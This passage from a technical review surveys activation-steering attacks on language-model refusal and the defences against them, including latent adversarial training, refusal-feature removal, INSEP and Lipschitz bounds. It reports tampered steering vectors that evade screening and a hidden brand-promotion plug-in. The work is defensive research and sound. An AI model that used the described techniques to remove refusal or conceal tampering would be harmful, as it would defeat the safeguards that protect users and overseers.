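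In tests of four traits on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the models answered 20–55% of harmful requests when given tampered vectors. With untampered vectors at the same strength, they answered less than 11% in seven of the eight trait-model pairs and 25% in the other. Tampering raised the vector's cosine similarity with the direction that suppresses refusal from at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59.

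Ordinary checks would have missed most of the tampering. The tampered vectors produced the advertised trait about as reliably as the untampered ones. In seven cases, the tampered vector's norm was between 0.96 and 1.20 times that of the untampered vector. A language model that screened the texts for harmful content or tampering flagged only 17 of 960.

Removing the component along the refusal direction worked much better here than in the audit. It eliminated 82% of the added harm on average and hardly affected the trait. This makes sense because the attacker had aimed at exactly the direction that the defence removes.

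In the case where the attack had worked best, Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested an attacker who keeps the cosine below 0.10 to avoid detection, and who achieved only 3% of the original increase in harmful answers. They did not test attacks on other directions, and Li and Kasneci's results suggest that these can matter more.

### A limit on length is not a limit on harm

Under the linear account of refusal, a vector of length 3 pointing opposite to r lowers the reading as much as a vector of length 10 whose cosine with r is −0.3. A vector of length 100 at right angles to r doesn't change the reading at all. Just before the final normalisation, a perturbation ten times as long as the activation and in the same direction leaves the prediction practically unchanged, because normalisation discards the length.

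Small components of a vector can reverse its effect. Azizi and colleagues removed sharp components from their refusal vector that were at most 22% as long as the vector itself. These components had made the vector weaken refusals instead of strengthening them.

A norm cap limits harm if it is smaller than the shortest harmful perturbation in every context. A cap that small might also rule out useful steering, since FishBack and other methods often need longer vectors to reduce side effects. The alternative is to limit harm directly by testing what the steered model does.

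Tests on ordinary inputs can miss failures caused by steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to reduce needless refusals. The models largely kept their fluency and related behaviour on ordinary inputs, but consistently failed to keep that behaviour when the inputs changed. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model with jailbreaks before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

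Tests for harmful answers would still miss the plug-in that Yan and colleagues built to demonstrate the risk. It strengthens refusals, as advertised, but also makes the model promote a chosen brand when users ask for shopping advice, with a success rate of up to 97.8%. A defence that suppresses unusual activation changes while the model runs reduced that rate by 80%.

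## Can training shrink the harmful part of the reachable set?

Training can increase the size of the perturbation an adversary needs to get a harmful answer, but it can't protect against perturbations of unlimited size. If a model has no output biases, an adversary who can perturb its last layer by slightly more than the activation's norm can force it to output almost any text, token by token, regardless of how it was trained. To do this, the adversary must already have the text. The goal of training is to stop smaller perturbations from making the model produce harmful content the adversary doesn't already have.

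### Training against the worst perturbation

Latent adversarial training alternates between a search for a perturbation that makes the model misbehave and an update of the weights that makes it behave well despite that perturbation. Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ỹ a harmful answer. Write f for the layers below the perturbation, g for the layers above it, θ for the weights and ℓ for the loss on an answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The developer then tries to solve

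min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} [ ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) − ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

averaged over many requests. The expression in brackets is the log-odds of the harmful answer against the refusal.

Suppose the refusal leads the harmful answer by m without a perturbation, and let q be the gradient of that lead with respect to the activation. In a linear approximation, the worst perturbation of norm ε cuts the lead to m − ε‖q‖. With m = 3, ‖q‖ = 1 and ε = 6, the lead becomes −3, so the harmful answer scores higher than the refusal. Training can prevent this by raising m above 6 or lowering ‖q‖ below 0.5. A larger m may also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while a smaller ‖q‖ weakens useful steering along the same direction.

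*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical configuration. The perturbation δ has a Euclidean norm below 6.0 and enters at the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. The inner search takes 16 steps of projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and shortens δ whenever its norm exceeds the bound. The outer step then makes four updates to a small set of added weights.

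The radius only limits the length of the perturbations used in training. The model may still fail under a perturbation within the radius, because 16 search steps can miss the worst case. The search may also stop well short of the radius. With its learning rate of 0.001 and an optimiser like Adam, 16 steps would move a vector with 4,096 coordinates a distance of at most about 1.

By the rough figures for LLaMA-3.2-1B, a radius of 6 is about 65% of the mean activation norm at the bottom of the network and 0.6% at the top. The perturbations that Gu and colleagues used to break refusals had the same norm as the activation, so they would be outside the ball of that radius at every layer.

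### The 2024 results

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested the method on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They perturbed the prompt tokens at four layers, with a separate limit for each layer, and combined this with ordinary refusal training and perturbations of the token embeddings. The table gives the results for Llama 3. The first four rows are attack success rates, as judged by a language model.

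| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of a compliant answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus optimised suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
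| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The combined method took about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone, while R2D2, an earlier method that trains against optimised text suffixes, took 6,558 times as many. On Llama 2, the combined method still matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

The last column includes perturbations at both the embeddings and the inner layers, so it doesn't show how much the inner-layer perturbations contributed. The attacks all use text, so they show that the training made harmful answers harder to reach with a prompt, but they don't measure how large an activation perturbation the model can now withstand. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives some theory for why training on perturbed vectors should help against text attacks. It proves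 an upper bound on the error under attack after training on perturbed embeddings, though only for a simplified attention model.

### What it costs

Later tests showed much larger side effects. Assogba and colleagues trained four models with the configuration above and attacked them with twelve text jailbreaks. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. Each entry gives the score before and after training.

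| Model | Safety | Instruction following | Fluency on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 |

Llama's near-perfect safety score is misleading, because text too garbled to follow also counts as safe. Qwen became considerably safer with little degradation, but it remained the least safe of the four. Each result comes from a single setting, so a smaller radius might have given Llama a better balance. Sheshadri and colleagues also penalised changes to Llama 3's predictions on harmless text. Assogba and colleagues' objective has no such penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

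The inner search also takes a lot of computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight search steps take about two-thirds of the computation. For models that classify text, they ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed and trained only a small correction to the activations. This cut computation per training step by 29.6% but moderately reduced robustness. Correcting only the last token did not work, because attention carries perturbations from earlier tokens.

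In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) remove the activation's component along the refusal direction and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. They argue that this removal approximates the worst perturbation, so they use it instead of searching for one. This takes much less compute, but the training covers only perturbations that resemble the removal.

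### Where refusal ends up

Training can also change how a model represents refusal without necessarily making refusal harder to remove. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained against perturbed embeddings, and one trained against perturbations at the fourth layer. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they took the difference between the two activations, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. They then removed each model's refusal direction at every layer and token, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

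| Model | Variance in the first two components | Still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 20.4% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 49% | 38.1% |
| Perturbed fourth layer | about 75% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. They conclude that the model became more vulnerable to its own refusal vector, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap. The advantage of training on perturbed embeddings is much clearer.

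The vector taken from the latently trained model lowered refusals in all three models more than the other vectors did. With that same vector, the latently trained model resisted somewhat better than the others. So the low figure of 16.9% reflects a stronger attack as much as a weaker model. A developer who publishes the weights is still exposed to this attack, because anyone who has them can compute the model's own vector.

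If concentration makes refusal easier to remove, spreading it out should help. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank of refusal, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component, and weaken attacks that remove the refusal vector. For the three models of Abbas and colleagues, stable rank is about 2.3 with perturbed embeddings, 2.0 originally and 1.85 with latent training. Their resistance follows the same order, but three versions of one model are too few to establish a rule.

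Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead try to make the attacker's estimate useless. They take the refusal direction, read off the activation along it, and measure how well the readings separate harmful from harmless requests:

(difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separation is 8. Moving the means to 3.2 and 2.8 reduces it to 0.08. INSEP lowers the separation while penalising any loss of the original refusals and harmless answers. The model therefore has to base its refusals on something that remains after this direction is removed.

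Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, including latent adversarial training and the method of Yu and colleagues. They ran five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The attackers could choose the layer and strength, and the overall score also penalised incoherent or evasive answers. INSEP had the best average score. However, four of the attacks use estimated directions, either editing the weights to remove them or shifting activations along them, and the fifth supplies the start of an answer. None uses gradients to search for an arbitrary harmful δ, so the reachable set could still contain harmful outputs that these attacks don't find.

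### Limiting sensitivity by design

A developer can instead limit how strongly the network responds to any perturbation, by enforcing a small Lipschitz constant during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, cap the largest singular value of each weight matrix after every training step. They also remove layer normalisation, rescale attention, and change the residual connection of an N-layer model to

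((N − 1)/N)·h + (1/N)·block(h)

If a block doesn't stretch a perturbation, this weighted average doesn't either, whereas an ordinary residual connection could double it. But if the blocks have a Lipschitz constant of 100, each layer can still stretch a perturbation 9.25-fold, or about 4 × 10¹¹-fold over 12 layers.

A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. For a model with 145 million parameters trained on web text, the cost was far higher:

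| Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| none | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be a useful guarantee. It is probably very loose, since the largest activation coordinate Newhouse and colleagues observed in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. The model may therefore be far less sensitive than its bound allows, but that would have to be shown another way.

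Even a bound of 10 does little to limit the change in an individual token's logit, because it applies to the root mean square of the change over all logits. If the embeddings change by a root mean square of 0.1, the logits can change by a root mean square of 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single logit could then move by up to 224.

### Margin regularisation

A milder option is to add a penalty for unstable attention to the training loss. Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, derive one by treating attention as a probabilistic model of the embeddings. When each activation is a single number, the penalty at one position is

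−ln|1 − a·Var|

where Var is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier tokens' values. The product a·Var also appears in the proof that attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The penalty is 0.69 when the product is 0.5, 4.6 when it is 0.99, and infinite when it is 1. Agarwal and colleagues call 1 − a·Var a margin, although it is unrelated to the gap between two logits. An extra attention layer on the embeddings computes the penalty, and the rest of the model stays as it was.

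In a model with 27.5 million parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was almost unchanged, at 15.57 with the penalty and 15.53 without it. Adding random noise to the embeddings raised perplexity 776-fold without the penalty and 365-fold with it. Neither model was usable at this noise level, because even a 365-fold increase brings perplexity to about 5,700, and guessing uniformly among the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary would give 8,192. The noise had the same absolute size for both models, so the penalty could have helped simply by making the embeddings longer. Larger penalties brought no further benefit.

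These tests used random noise, which is usually far less harmful than the worst perturbation of the same size. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly states that regularisation in general usually takes less compute than adversarial training but can be less effective against targeted attacks.

### Resisting only the harmful perturbations

A network with a Lipschitz constant of zero would resist every perturbation, but it would also give the same prediction for every text. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gets close to this limit with image classifiers, selecting a constant of 0.032, the smallest still distinguishable from zero in training. The classifiers lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues found that a small constant harms next-token prediction much more, perhaps because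 texts that differ only slightly often need different continuations.

Any training method can provide only limited robustness if the model must still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request and answers a similar harmless one, and their activations at some layer are a distance D apart, counting all token positions. Refusing and answering must tie somewhere on the straight line between the two sets of activations. That point is within D/2 of at least one of them, so the two decisions can't both withstand every perturbation of size up to D/2. A developer can move the boundary towards the harmless request, but then smaller perturbations will cause needless refusals.

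On harmful requests, a model only needs to resist changes that lead to harmful answers. Latent adversarial training comes close to this aim because it perturbs only harmful requests. It is not perfectly selective, because its loss rewards a particular refusal text and so also penalises perturbations that only change the language of the refusal.

Some models resist steering without being trained to. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself in 3.8% of cases and returned to the topic while the steering continued. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction can strengthen this resistance. But the paper warns that the resistance may also interfere with beneficial steering, because the model can't distinguish it from harmful steering.

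There is better evidence that hardening is selective between requests than between perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues' hardened Llama 3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones, and Qwen lost little of its ability to follow instructions. These tests don't show whether a vector for, say, answering in Spanish works as well on the hardened model as before.

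*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. During training, Yi and colleagues remove the refusal feature only in the coordinates where it varies least between requests. The trained model tends to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, so they train a linear classifier to recognise such requests and, while the model runs, shift their activations just far enough to bring the classifier's score below a threshold. They report fewer needless refusals and a better balance of safety and usefulness than existing defences. Because this correction is a form of steering, the trained model must still respond to it, and an adversary with write access could try the same shift on a harmful request.

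### Why surviving attacks is not a certificate

*LiST* (2026), a method for training Lipschitz-constrained networks, sets out how tests and proofs bracket the true robustness at a given budget:

certified share ≤ truly robust share ≤ share that survives the attacks tried

If a hardened model refuses 95% of harmful requests under attack, the share it would refuse under every perturbation within the budget is at most 95%. Without a certificate, the only proven lower bound on that share is zero, and the verifiers described earlier can provide certificates only for small models and tiny budgets.

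The upper limit is informative only if the attacks fit the model. The refusal vectors of Abbas and colleagues varied widely in effect depending on their source model, so a test with borrowed vectors can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) avoids this problem for text attacks by training a new attacker against each combination of model and defence. These attackers did not seem to transfer easily to other models. For activation attacks, the equivalent test repeats the inner search on the finished model with more steps, new starting points, and layers left out of training.
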